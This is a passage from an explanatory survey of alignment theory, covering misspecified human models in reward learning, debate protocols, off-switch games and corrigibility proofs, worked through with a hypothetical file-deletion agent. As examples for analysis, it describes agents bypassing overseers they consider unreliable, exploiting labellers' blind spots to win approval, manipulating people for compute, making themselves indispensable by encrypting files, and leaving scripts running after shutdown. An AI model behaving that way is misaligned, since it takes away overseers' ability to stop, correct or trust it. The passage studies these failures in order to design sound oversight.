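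Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that preferring simpler ones does not help here. Explanation C is only about two minus signs longer than A. An explanation in which the engineer wants nothing and follows a fixed list of responses is simpler still. A realistic account of a person has to include details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price they will pay, and why this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The researchers prove that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible in any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the realistic one is longer, and support this with evidence about how complicated human biases are.

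Breaking the tie requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or rationality that no observation can establish. Assuming that people do what they want more often than not is enough to reject C, and the noisily rational model includes this assumption. But that model also leads the learner to choose A over B, because it treats consistent choices as evidence of what a person wants. If B is true, the agent learns the engineer's carelessness as a goal. The company could instead assume that people choose more reliably after opening a file, or that a request to restore data is better evidence than the approval that deleted it. Either assumption could lead the learner to B, but someone at the company has to adopt and defend it. Armstrong and Mindermann are not pessimistic about finding such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's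 wishes and mistakes and so must already share some.

### Which wrong models are harmless

Any behavioural model simple enough to use will be partly wrong about people. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors matter. If people with true reward function R* follow a model g but the learner assumes f, the learner will settle on a reward function R′ with f(R′) = g(R*). The error is harmless if R′ and R* are always equivalent. In the paper's weaker sense of equivalence, the two reward functions have the same best policies, and in the stronger sense, they rank all policies in the same order.

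| Assumed model | How people really choose | Same best policies? | Same full ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | Noisily rational, with a different β | Yes | Yes |
| Noisily rational | Every action is possible and the best ones are the most likely | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Always optimal | Any other way | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Any standard model | As assumed, but with a different discount rate or different beliefs about what actions lead to | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

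The second row is encouraging for the noisily rational model. An engineer might make the better choice 99% of the time in the morning and 51% late on a Friday, and the learner would still find the best policy. But it could misjudge how bad the alternatives are, which matters if the agent cannot carry out the best policy and has to settle for another. The row also excludes some ordinary behaviour. In the cup-stacking experiment by Kwon and colleagues, most people chose the tower worth fewer points on average, so the best action was not the most likely one.

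The last row covers errors that look minor, such as assuming the wrong discount rate. The discount rate γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps after each step of delay. Suppose that deleting a file now is worth 9 points to the engineer, and having it next month is worth 9.7. An impatient engineer with a monthly γ of 0.90 values the file at 8.73 points today and approves the deletion. An agent that knows the 9 points but assumes a γ of 0.95 will explain the same behaviour by valuing the file at about 9.19 points next month. If 0.95 is the right rate for the company's planning, the file is worth 9.7 × 0.95, or about 9.2 points, today, and the agent should keep it. But the agent multiplies its estimate of 9.19 by 0.95, gets 8.73, and deletes the file.

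Skalse and Abate note that their theorems require the best policies to be exactly the same, but that a slightly wrong discount rate will presumably lead to a similar policy in most situations. Their later, longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), therefore also measures how far apart two reward functions are. They point out there that most IRL methods discount by a constant factor γ per step, whereas behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, steeply at first and more slowly later. If so, no single value of γ is correct.

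Even a correct behavioural model may fail when the agent moves to a new environment. Suppose that 5% of deleted files turn out to be needed, and that the engineer values a harmless deletion at 1 point and the loss of a needed file at −10. A deletion is then worth 0.45 points on average. A reward function that gives 0.45 points to every deletion, whether or not the file is needed, explains the engineer's choices just as well. In another office, where 20% of deleted files are needed, a deletion is worth −1.2 points on average, but an agent with that reward function would keep deleting. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee the right policy after such a change.

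### How a small error in the model becomes a large error in the goal

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how far the learned goal can be from the true one when the assumed model of human behaviour is almost right. They first show that, for any recorded data and any assumed model with a continuous range of actions, people's true behaviour could be arbitrarily close to the model and still make the squared error in the learned goal more than half its largest possible value.

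In one of their constructions, with illustrative numbers added, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a learner tries to infer their favourite number from the choice. The person picks 0.9, so the learner infers that they like high numbers. The person behaves as the learner assumes, except that if their favourite is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the learner's model predicts to pick a number in a window a trillionth wide around 0.9. This exception affects only about one choice in a thousand, but someone who knew about it would see the choice of 0.9 as overwhelming evidence that the favourite is close to 0.

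Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the exception has to sit exactly where the recorded choice happens to fall. They rule out such cases by requiring behaviour to change smoothly with the goal. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as some reward grows, it must not become more attractive again as that reward grows further. The technical name is strong log-concavity. If the true behaviour and the model both satisfy it with strength c, then

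average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × model error,

where the model error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between real and predicted choices, averaged over the situations the person encounters. A better model then guarantees a smaller bound. The researchers also give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, and they warn that someone who relies on the bound without checking the condition could get a very bad result and not know it.

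The bound can also be too loose to use. For a person who discounts at γ when the learner assumes γ′, Hong and colleagues limit the model error to

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.95, this comes to 40. If c is 1, the squared error in the goal is at most 80, which is no help if the goal is a number between 0 and 1.

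Experiments give a more favourable picture than these worst cases. Ten people, some from the researchers' own laboratory, played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings, treated it as the true human, and tried to infer the pad's position using a series of models, from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position, and no small model error led to a large goal error. This is encouraging, but the test had only one unknown number, and every improvement moved the model directly towards the imitation. Researchers improving a model of real engineers don't know which direction is right.

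*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulations in which assuming noisy rationality led to very poor inferences when people had a different bias. In many cases, identifying the right kind of bias, such as short-sightedness, was enough, even with the wrong value for its strength. For a safety case, finding out that engineers approve anything labelled "old" may therefore be more useful than a precise estimate of β.

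### Errors that more data removes and errors it preserves

Suppose several people estimate the same quantity and the learner takes the average. If each estimate has a systematic error b, which everyone shares, and independent noise with variance σ², the expected squared error of the average of n estimates is

b² + σ²/n.

More estimates shrink only the second term. The same happens when people label files as "keep" or "delete" and the learner uses the majority label. In one hypothetical company, labellers make random mistakes on 20% of all files. In another, they label 95% of files perfectly, but the other 5% are important backups with names like "temp_2", and nine out of ten labellers mark those for deletion.

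| Labels per file | Files wrong, random mistakes | Files wrong, misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 4.96% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 5.0% |

The second company has far fewer errors when each file gets a single label. With 25 labels per file, the first company has almost no errors, but the second has lost almost every misleading backup. Agreement between labellers doesn't reveal the problem either, since nine out of ten agree on the wrong answer.

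An agent that learns to win approval can make this worse. Suppose it discovers that requests to delete files with "temp" in the name nearly always succeed, and backups with such names grow from 5% of its requests to half of them. Wrong approvals then rise from 4.5% of requests to 45%, although the engineer is no more careless. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) likewise argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that AI outputs may be more strongly correlated than human ones because the systems share weights, data and training methods. If so, replacing 25 human labellers with 25 copies of a model would remove less of the noise than the formula suggests.

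### What theorems about debate assume of the judge

Debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. One system defends an answer and another attacks it, and they narrow the dispute until a person can settle it. For example, a dispute over whether it is safe to delete a database might come down to whether one line in a configuration file refers to that database. An engineer judging the debate would then need to read only that line.

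An obvious weakness is that a dishonest debater can hide a mistake where nobody can find it. Suppose the debaters know that a very large number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which one to challenge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose different rules:

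1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely a "yes" is.
2. Alice breaks the question into a few smaller claims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability was too high or too low. She gains points if his new probabilities support her and loses points if they don't.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with it.
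5. At the last level, the human judge answers, and the score depends on how far Bob's probability was from that answer.

Bob no longer has to find the mistake. With ten ranges, he can give each a 10% chance of containing a factor, and Alice cannot gain unless she knows more than he does. The researchers prove that training with these rules leads Alice to answer nearly all questions correctly if training reaches the right equilibrium, she knows the answers to her own smaller claims, and her arguments are stable. Stability with parameter ρ means that if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, overturning a quarter of those findings removes the majority, so ρ is 4. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. A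 July 2026 revision corrects the error.

The theorem represents the judge as an oracle, a function that always returns the same yes or no to a given question, regardless of who is asking, how the question came up, or how tired the judge is. The oracle cannot be wrong, because the theorem defines the correct answer to the original question as the one that follows from the oracle's answers. If the engineer believes that files named "temp" are never needed, Alice's correct answer is to delete them. The theorem therefore guarantees the conclusion that the judge's own opinions would support if someone could check the whole argument.

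Stability protects against a judge's random mistakes, but not against mistakes the judge makes every time. Suppose the judge makes random mistakes on 1% of the final questions, and an argument has three levels with ρ = 4. Applying the stability condition at each level limits the chance of a wrong conclusion to 4 × 4 × 4 × 1%, or 64%. This limit is weak, but it shrinks as the judge becomes more reliable or answers each question several times. If the judge always gets a particular question wrong, ε is 1 for that question, and the condition gives no limit.

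Later theorems, including those in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), also represent human judgement as a function that returns yes or no. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that if a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate, which is 23 bits for a million gates. This saves a great deal of work, but every bit then matters. A judge who misreads each bit with an independent probability of 2% would make at least one mistake in 37% of debates that require reading 23 bits.

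In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline the argument a company could make for using a debate-trained agent in its own AI research, and state separately the premises that the theorems leave out. They expect the judge's random errors to cancel out during training, so their concern is systematic error. Because people are too slow to judge every training debate, the company would train a model to imitate them. The argument then requires that the human judges have a bounded systematic error compared with reality, and that the model have a bounded systematic error compared with the judges. If the judges are wrong on at most 3% of questions and the model differs from them on at most 2%, the model is wrong on at most 5%, provided both figures refer to the same mix of questions.

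For the human premise, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematical ones. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check, and that judges may have undiscovered biases. They also leave out questions involving value judgements. Even so, they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

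Recent experiments give reasons for caution about both premises. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. A weak model may therefore be a poor substitute for a human judge, even if the two usually agree before a debate begins. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods had seemed to help people check the output of AI models. They concluded that the people had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that many debate experiments instead give the debaters an advantage, by letting them see a text that the judge cannot, and that the benefits of debate were smaller in later tests on mathematics, coding and logic.

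### Allowing the judge to be wrong

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a weaker assumption: the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones. To make debate safe under this assumption, the protocol lets Bob replace up to that fraction of the judge's answers with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument survives every set of changes Bob is allowed to make. An argument that depends on one answer from the engineer about "temp" files would fail, because Bob could change that answer. Alice would also need evidence of another kind, such as a log showing that no program has opened the file for a year.

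The fraction of questions a judge gets wrong has to refer to a particular mix of questions. Irving contrasts the questions people normally receive with those that trained debaters produce. If the judge is wrong on 1% of normal questions, and the debaters learn to ask only questions from that 1%, the judge could be wrong every time. A company can at least test judges on questions collected from the debaters. It should repeat the test after further training, because the mix may have changed.

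In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. One reply is to compare the judge's answers with those of a larger team with more expertise and time. This would reveal careless mistakes but not errors the team shares. Another is to raise ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it slightly. This finds the largest error rate at which the method is still useful, but provides no evidence that people's error rate is below it.

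Dai also points out that Bob may be able to use his whole allowance on the few answers that matter for the current question. If one question in a thousand concerns the database under discussion and ε is 1%, he can change every relevant answer, and Alice cannot win even if she is right. For the deletion agent, useless data would then stay on the disk, which is tolerable. The problem would be more serious for an agent whose users need an answer.

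### Demonstrations meant to teach

A person giving a demonstration can choose what to show, unlike a judge, who answers questions that someone else has chosen. Standard inverse reinforcement learning does not account for this choice and models the person as if they were working alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows what a robot can gain by assuming that the person is trying to teach it.

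In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds one block, then the robot adds the last. The "wide" shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top. Only the person knows which shape they want.

Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability b, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone working alone would always do this for the wide shape and would do it half the time for the tall one, so Bayes' rule raises the probability to

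b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

If b is 20%, the result is 33%, so the robot still expects the tall shape and puts its own block on top. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have added one at the side, which also makes the tall shape. Whenever b is below one-third, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it, even if they never make a mistake and the robot knows that.

A robot can instead assume that the person is trying to teach it. A person who wants the tall shape and knows that the robot is watching would put their block on top, since that removes all doubt without hindering the task. The robot therefore concludes that a block at the side means the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning leads to the best possible teamwork whenever each goal has actions that signal only that goal and do not hinder the team. They call the robot corrigible because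 the person can steer it to any goal, whatever it believed at first. This does not settle whether an agent should obey a person who may be mistaken.

The proof applies in the limit where the person and the robot are perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fisac checked it by calculation but did not test it on people. Suppose the person is building without trying to teach the robot. If they want the tall shape, they put their block at the side half the time, and the robot then confidently helps with the wrong shape. With b at 20%, the robot fails this way in 40% of all tasks. The standard robot fails only when the person wants the wide shape, which is 20% of tasks. The teaching assumption therefore reduces failures in this example only if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fisac reply to a related objection from earlier work that their robot gives people more control whether or not the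 model of them is accurate. That is true for someone who knows how the robot will interpret each move, but a new user may not know this.

The strength of the signal also depends on how noisy the learner is assumed to be. The robot predicts a teacher's moves by modelling a person who chooses them for a noisily rational learner. Suppose b is 20% and the teacher's β is 10. If the modelled learner's β is 1, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape to about 95%. If the learner's β is 10, it almost always builds the tall shape whatever the teacher does, so the modelled teacher has little reason to prefer either move and the probability barely rises above 20%. The designer chooses the learner's β, so that choice needs to be tested with real users.

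A company can make the teaching assumption more accurate by telling people when they are giving a lesson. An engineer who tidies folders during ordinary work may leave some untouched only because it is time to go home, and an agent that treated this as a lesson would infer that those folders are important. In a session set aside for teaching, the engineer could deliberately include cases that the agent is likely to confuse, such as an old backup that is still needed and one that is not. The agent should show what it is unsure about before the session so that the engineer can choose those cases well.

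## Overseers who know when to stop the agent

An agent will get some of people's goals wrong even after careful teaching, so most companies also want an overseer who can stop individual actions. A safety proof for this setup has to show both that the agent lets the overseer decide and that the overseer's decisions lead to good results. These two claims need different assumptions about the overseer, and a person who satisfies one set may not satisfy the other.

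### Why an agent might accept an off switch

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when this reason disappears. In their game, the agent is considering an action worth U to a person. The agent wants whatever is best for that person but is unsure of U. The person knows U but cannot simply write down everything they want. The agent moves first and has three options:

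- Act at once, which is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Wait for the person to decide. This is worth U if they allow the action and 0 if they switch the agent off.

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as much as U and at least as much as 0. Averaging over everything the agent thinks possible gives

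E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

If an action has a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −20, acting at once is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 on average. A rational overseer would stop the action whenever it was harmful, so waiting for the overseer's decision is worth 9.5 on average.

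The argument works only if the person's answer depends on U. If someone approves 90% of requests at random, waiting is worth 0.9 × 8.5, or 7.65, and the agent does better by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off by such a person to being struck by lightning, from which the agent learns nothing about its plan.

The agent also has to be uncertain about U. If it is certain, it can learn nothing from the person's answer, and waiting is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake. According to the paper, it is sometimes appropriate for the agent not to wait. For example, a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool should not show the toddler a big red off switch.

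The approval gate stops the deletion agent from acting immediately. The game describes what the agent would have reason to do if it found credentials that bypass the gate, and which requests a designer with the same estimates would exempt from approval.

### An overseer who is right with probability p

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the person make the right choice with probability p. In the example, waiting then has two possible results other than zero. The person may allow a good action, or they may wrongly allow a harmful one. The expected value is

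0.95 × p × 10 + 0.05 × (1 − p) × (−20) = 10.5p − 1.

The agent expects at least 8.5 from waiting only if p, the probability that the overseer is right, is at least 9.5/10.5, or about 0.905. If the agent believes that the overseer is right 90% of the time, it expects 8.45 from waiting, so it acts alone.

The formula to use for the general theorem is the one in its proof. The printed statement uses the probability that the person is right about a harmful action, where the proof uses the probability that they are wrong. With the printed formula, waiting in this example would be worth 8.5p, so even a perfect overseer would add nothing.

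The threshold rises as the agent becomes more confident. If the agent puts the chance of −20 at 1% instead of 5%, the overseer has to be right 98.0% of the time, and at 0.1%, 99.8%. An agent that wrongly thinks its plan is almost certainly good will therefore ignore an overseer who is right 99% of the time, even though this is when it most needs correcting.

A single p also hides an important difference between two kinds of mistake. Wängberg and colleagues allow the probability of a right choice to differ for good and harmful actions. Let q be the miss rate and r the share of good actions that the overseer refuses. Waiting is better than acting if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it loses:

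(1 − q) × 1 > r × 9.5.

| Overseer | Harmful actions missed | Good actions refused | Value of waiting | Agent's choice (acting is worth 8.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 0% | 8.6 | Waits |
| Strict | 0% | 15% | 8.1 | Acts alone |

The agent defers to an overseer who misses nine in ten harmful actions but bypasses one who catches them all. This is the right choice if the agent's numbers are right, because the strict overseer's interventions lose more value than they save. But most companies appoint an overseer because they don't trust those numbers, and this agent would bypass the more careful overseer.

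Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that a person who chooses wrongly in the model of Wängberg and colleagues is trying to minimise their own utility, which is an odd description of a mistake. In their version, people make mistakes because they cannot always tell similar options apart. The person first sends the agent a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. The agent estimates their preferences from these and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. The results are:

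| | Agent certain of the person's preferences | Agent uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person always chooses correctly | Deferring is as good as any alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Person sometimes chooses wrongly | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if the agent's uncertainty outweighs the person's errors |

The researchers also simulated 1,000 cases in which the agent received 30 noisy choices. An agent that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred, while agents that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they used rough approximations. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not build assistants on models that provide no measure of uncertainty.

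They then add a cost for communication. With this cost, an agent certain of the person's preferences never defers, even to someone who is always right. In the earlier example, an uncertain agent would still ask a perfect overseer as long as the cost is less than 1, the difference between 9.5 and 8.5.

The way a company collects preferences can also make people look less reliable than they are. In a follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that training usually forces people to pick one of two answers, even if they consider the two incomparable. Someone who finds them incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The agent then treats the person as error-prone, which gives it less reason to defer to them. Letting people reply that they cannot choose would avoid this.

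### When the agent and the overseer know different things

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and show that an agent may then have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. Their main example happens to be about deleting files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The agent has code that works on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

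| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person cannot tell which code a request concerns. Approving would be worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so they refuse, and +2 on version 2.0, so they approve. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair can do better if the agent runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0. The person then knows that every request is about code for 2.0 and approves only if their computer runs 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the best they can do without talking. If the agent could tell the person which code it has, the person could decide every case correctly, for an average of 2.

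Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the person knows everything the agent knows, and that never asking is optimal if the agent knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information or the agent less can make the agent ask less often. More information never lowers the best average result, but a designer cannot assume that it makes the agent more deferential. These theorems cover a single decision and assume that asking does not itself worsen the result.

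The safest approach for the deletion agent is to get close to the first extreme. If every request shows the engineer the file's contents, its access log and the agent's reason for deleting it, the agent has little private knowledge left to justify acting alone.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove a result that does not depend on what the agent wants. In their model, the agent acts, the overseer decides whether to request a shutdown, and the agent responds. They measure benefit to the person on a scale where 0 is neutral, and they use three conditions:

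- **Obedience:** if the overseer requests a shutdown, the agent and any other agents it has started are certain to shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the overseer requests a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the agent continue is worse in expectation than stopping it.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down has an expected benefit of at least 0.

Together, these imply that the expected benefit of using the agent is at least 0. To see why, let o be anything the overseer might observe. Write C(o) for the expected benefit if the agent continues and Z(o) for the expected benefit if it stops.

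1. If C(o) is less than Z(o), a vigilant overseer requests a shutdown and an obedient agent stops. The result is Z(o).
2. If C(o) is at least Z(o), the overseer may let the agent continue, which gives C(o), or stop it unnecessarily, which gives Z(o).
3. The expected benefit is therefore at least Z(o) whatever the overseer observes. Averaged over all observations, it is at least the expected benefit of shutting down, which caution keeps at 0 or above.

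The overseer may stop the agent as often as they like, so one who refuses every request still counts as vigilant. The strict overseer in the earlier table is vigilant too, but an agent that follows the off-switch calculation would never ask them.

Each condition rules out a different failure. Obedience rules out a deletion agent that stops when told to but leaves a scheduled script running. It applies even to requests the overseer would never normally make, because the definition considers what would happen if someone forced the request to occur.

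Caution prevents an agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose the deletion agent encrypts the company's files and keeps the only key in its memory. Letting it continue is worth −5, and stopping it is worth −50. A vigilant overseer therefore lets it continue, which leaves the company worse off than if it had never used the agent.

Vigilance rules out threats, deception and withheld information that would lead the overseer to let a harmful agent continue, but it allows some manipulation. In an example from Carey and Everitt, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. The agent does more good than harm overall, so a vigilant overseer has no reason to stop it.

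Carey and Everitt also consider an agent that shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. It needs no supervision, and if it is cautious, its expected benefit is again at least 0. But it has to know what the person wants. It may also manipulate the person's request and then disobey it, as long as the outcome is the one they would have preferred. This agent harms a person who wants above all to be obeyed.

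### What the overseer can see

The definition of vigilance uses the true expected benefit, given what the overseer observes and how the agent actually behaves, rather than the overseer's beliefs about the agent. Suppose an engineer sees only that a file is labelled "old backup", and that a good deletion is worth +1 and a harmful one −500. If one in 1,000 requests with this label is harmful, the expected benefit of approving one is 0.999 − 0.5, or about +0.5. An engineer who approves every such request is therefore vigilant, even when one of them destroys something important.

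Then the company updates the agent's language model, and the new version uses the label more loosely. Now one request in 100 is harmful, and approving is worth 0.99 − 5, or about −4. The engineer sees the same label and makes the same decision, but no longer counts as vigilant, so the theorem no longer applies.

Carey and Everitt therefore require the agent's policy to ensure that the overseer is vigilant with probability 1. They describe the three conditions together as a joint property of an agent and a particular person. A company that has tested its engineer with one version of the agent cannot assume that the result holds for the next version.

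An agent can help its overseer by giving them more information. The engineer in the second case sees only the label, so they have to refuse every old backup. If requests also showed when someone last opened each file, the engineer might be able to refuse only the dangerous ones. Carey and Everitt suggest training agents to describe the consequences of their plans, having AI advisers debate those plans, and using tools that examine a model's internal workings to detect lying. They expect some existing methods to be inadequate because ensuring vigilance with probability 1 is a strict requirement.

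Using the conditions directly is also circular, because vigilance and caution refer to the person's true values. A designer who could calculate those values could build an agent that maximises them, and would have much less need for an overseer.

### What missed requests cost

An overseer who misses some harmful actions can still make an agent worth using. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 requests are worth +1 each and the other 10 are worth −500 each. If the engineer approves every good request and misses a share q of the harmful ones, the expected benefit is

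990 − 5,000q.

| Miss rate | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 990 |
| 5% | 740 |
| 19.8% | 0 |
| 50% | −1,510 |
| 100% | −4,010 |

The benefit is positive for any miss rate below 19.8%, but this limit depends heavily on the other numbers. It falls to 15.8% if the engineer also refuses 20% of the good requests, and to about 2% if the loss from each harmful deletion is 5,000 instead of 500.

The benefit also depends on which requests the engineer misses. Suppose nine of the harmful deletions each cause a loss of 50 and the tenth causes a loss of 4,550, so the total is still 5,000. An engineer who misses only the tenth has a miss rate of 10%, well within the limit, but the benefit is 990 − 4,550, or −3,560. A company that measures a miss rate should therefore weight each miss by the harm it would cause.

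A batch can also do more harm than good when the average is positive. This happens if the engineer misses two or more harmful requests, which has an 8.6% chance with the original numbers, a miss rate of 5% and independent misses.

Carey and Everitt explain why their requirement leaves no room for misses. They call an agent non-obstructive if people would be at least as well off using it as shutting it down, under any change in their wishes and behaviour that leaves the overseer vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. They prove that an agent has this property exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. If the overseer ever fails to stop the agent when they should, some change in the person's wishes makes that one failure bad enough to outweigh everything else. In the example, even a miss rate of 0.1% gives a negative result if each harmful deletion counts as a loss of 100,000.

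The theorem requires a miss rate of zero because it puts no limit on the harm. A company that can limit the harm, for instance with the thirty-day recycle bin, can accept a higher rate and calculate the maximum.

### Deference from ranked objectives

The off-switch agent defers only to people it considers reliable. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids this by making deference an objective in its own right. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority:

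1. Wait for the person's decision (+1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off).
2. Keep the off switch working (between −1 and 0).
3. Send only true messages (+1 if all are true, otherwise −1).
4. Avoid side effects that close off future options (between −1 and 0).
5. Do the task well (between −B and B).

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, and the weights are far enough apart for the first objective to outweigh the rest. For example, let B be 20 and the weights 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1. If the agent waits instead of acting, it gains 2 × 83 = 166 on the first objective and loses nothing on the second. In the worst case, it loses 84 on truthfulness, 41 on side effects and 40 on the task, a total of 165, so waiting always scores higher.

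The calculation does not use the person's answer, so the theorem holds for every value of p. In the earlier example with +10 and −20, if the overseer is right half the time, waiting is worth 4.25 and acting is worth 8.5, so the off-switch agent would act, but Nayebi's agent would wait.

But waiting for a poor overseer does not produce good results. Nayebi gives an example in which the action is worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The agent waits, tells the truth and follows its instructions perfectly, and the person ends up with −2. A vigilant overseer would reduce the loss to 1, but avoiding a loss would also require caution. Nayebi's theorem that the agent does no harm on average therefore assumes both vigilance and caution, and its proof uses Carey and Everitt's result.

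An agent's truthfulness helps the overseer to be vigilant but does not ensure vigilance. Nayebi notes that a true message can still leave out crucial information. For example, the deletion agent could truthfully report that a file is two years old without mentioning that the payroll system reads it every month.

The proof also covers agents that have learned the five objectives imperfectly. Let e₁ be the most that the agent's policy falls short of the best possible total score, and e₂ the largest error in its estimate of that score. The probability that it acts without permission, switches itself off, lies or causes avoidable side effects is then at most

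C × (e₁ + 4e₂),

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. For the weights above, C is 7/3. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 11.7%, although the total score can vary by more than 300 points. Wider gaps reduce C, but larger weights also magnify any error in the objectives they multiply.

A failure can cause a loss of up to B, so the lower bound on expected benefit falls too. If the expected benefit with a vigilant overseer is 1 when nothing fails, then with a failure probability of 11.7%, the overall expected benefit is only guaranteed to be at least −1.45.

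Longer tasks weaken the bound further. An agent that discounts future rewards loses little of its total score by making a mistake late in the task, so it can score almost perfectly and still fail late. With a discount rate of 0.9 per step, the bound contains an extra factor of about 65 for a 20-step task and about 1,700 for a 50-step task. The multi-step theorem about benefit is even more demanding, because it is informative only if the lowest expected benefit without failures reaches B, the most any single step can be worth, and vigilance ensures only that this benefit is not negative.

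### Learning when to ask

An agent that waits for permission before every action may produce more requests than anyone can read. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an agent that learns when to ask. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and at the same time the person either trusts it or oversees it. The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would lead an agent to ask voluntarily.

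Their main theorem is that if the agent benefits from acting where it used to ask, the change cannot harm the person. It requires the game to be a Markov potential game. In such a game, a single function Φ of both parties' behaviour captures both of their incentives. When either party changes only its own behaviour, the value of the game to that party changes by exactly as much as Φ. It follows that

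value to the agent = Φ + a term that depends only on the person's behaviour,
value to the person = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's behaviour.

The theorem also assumes that the last term does not fall when the agent stops asking. This excludes a person who benefits from the questions themselves, such as an engineer who learns from them how the company's systems work.

To prove this, suppose the agent gains 3 by acting instead of asking in some situation. The person's behaviour has not changed, so Φ must have risen by 3. The person's other term has not fallen, so the person also gains at least 3.

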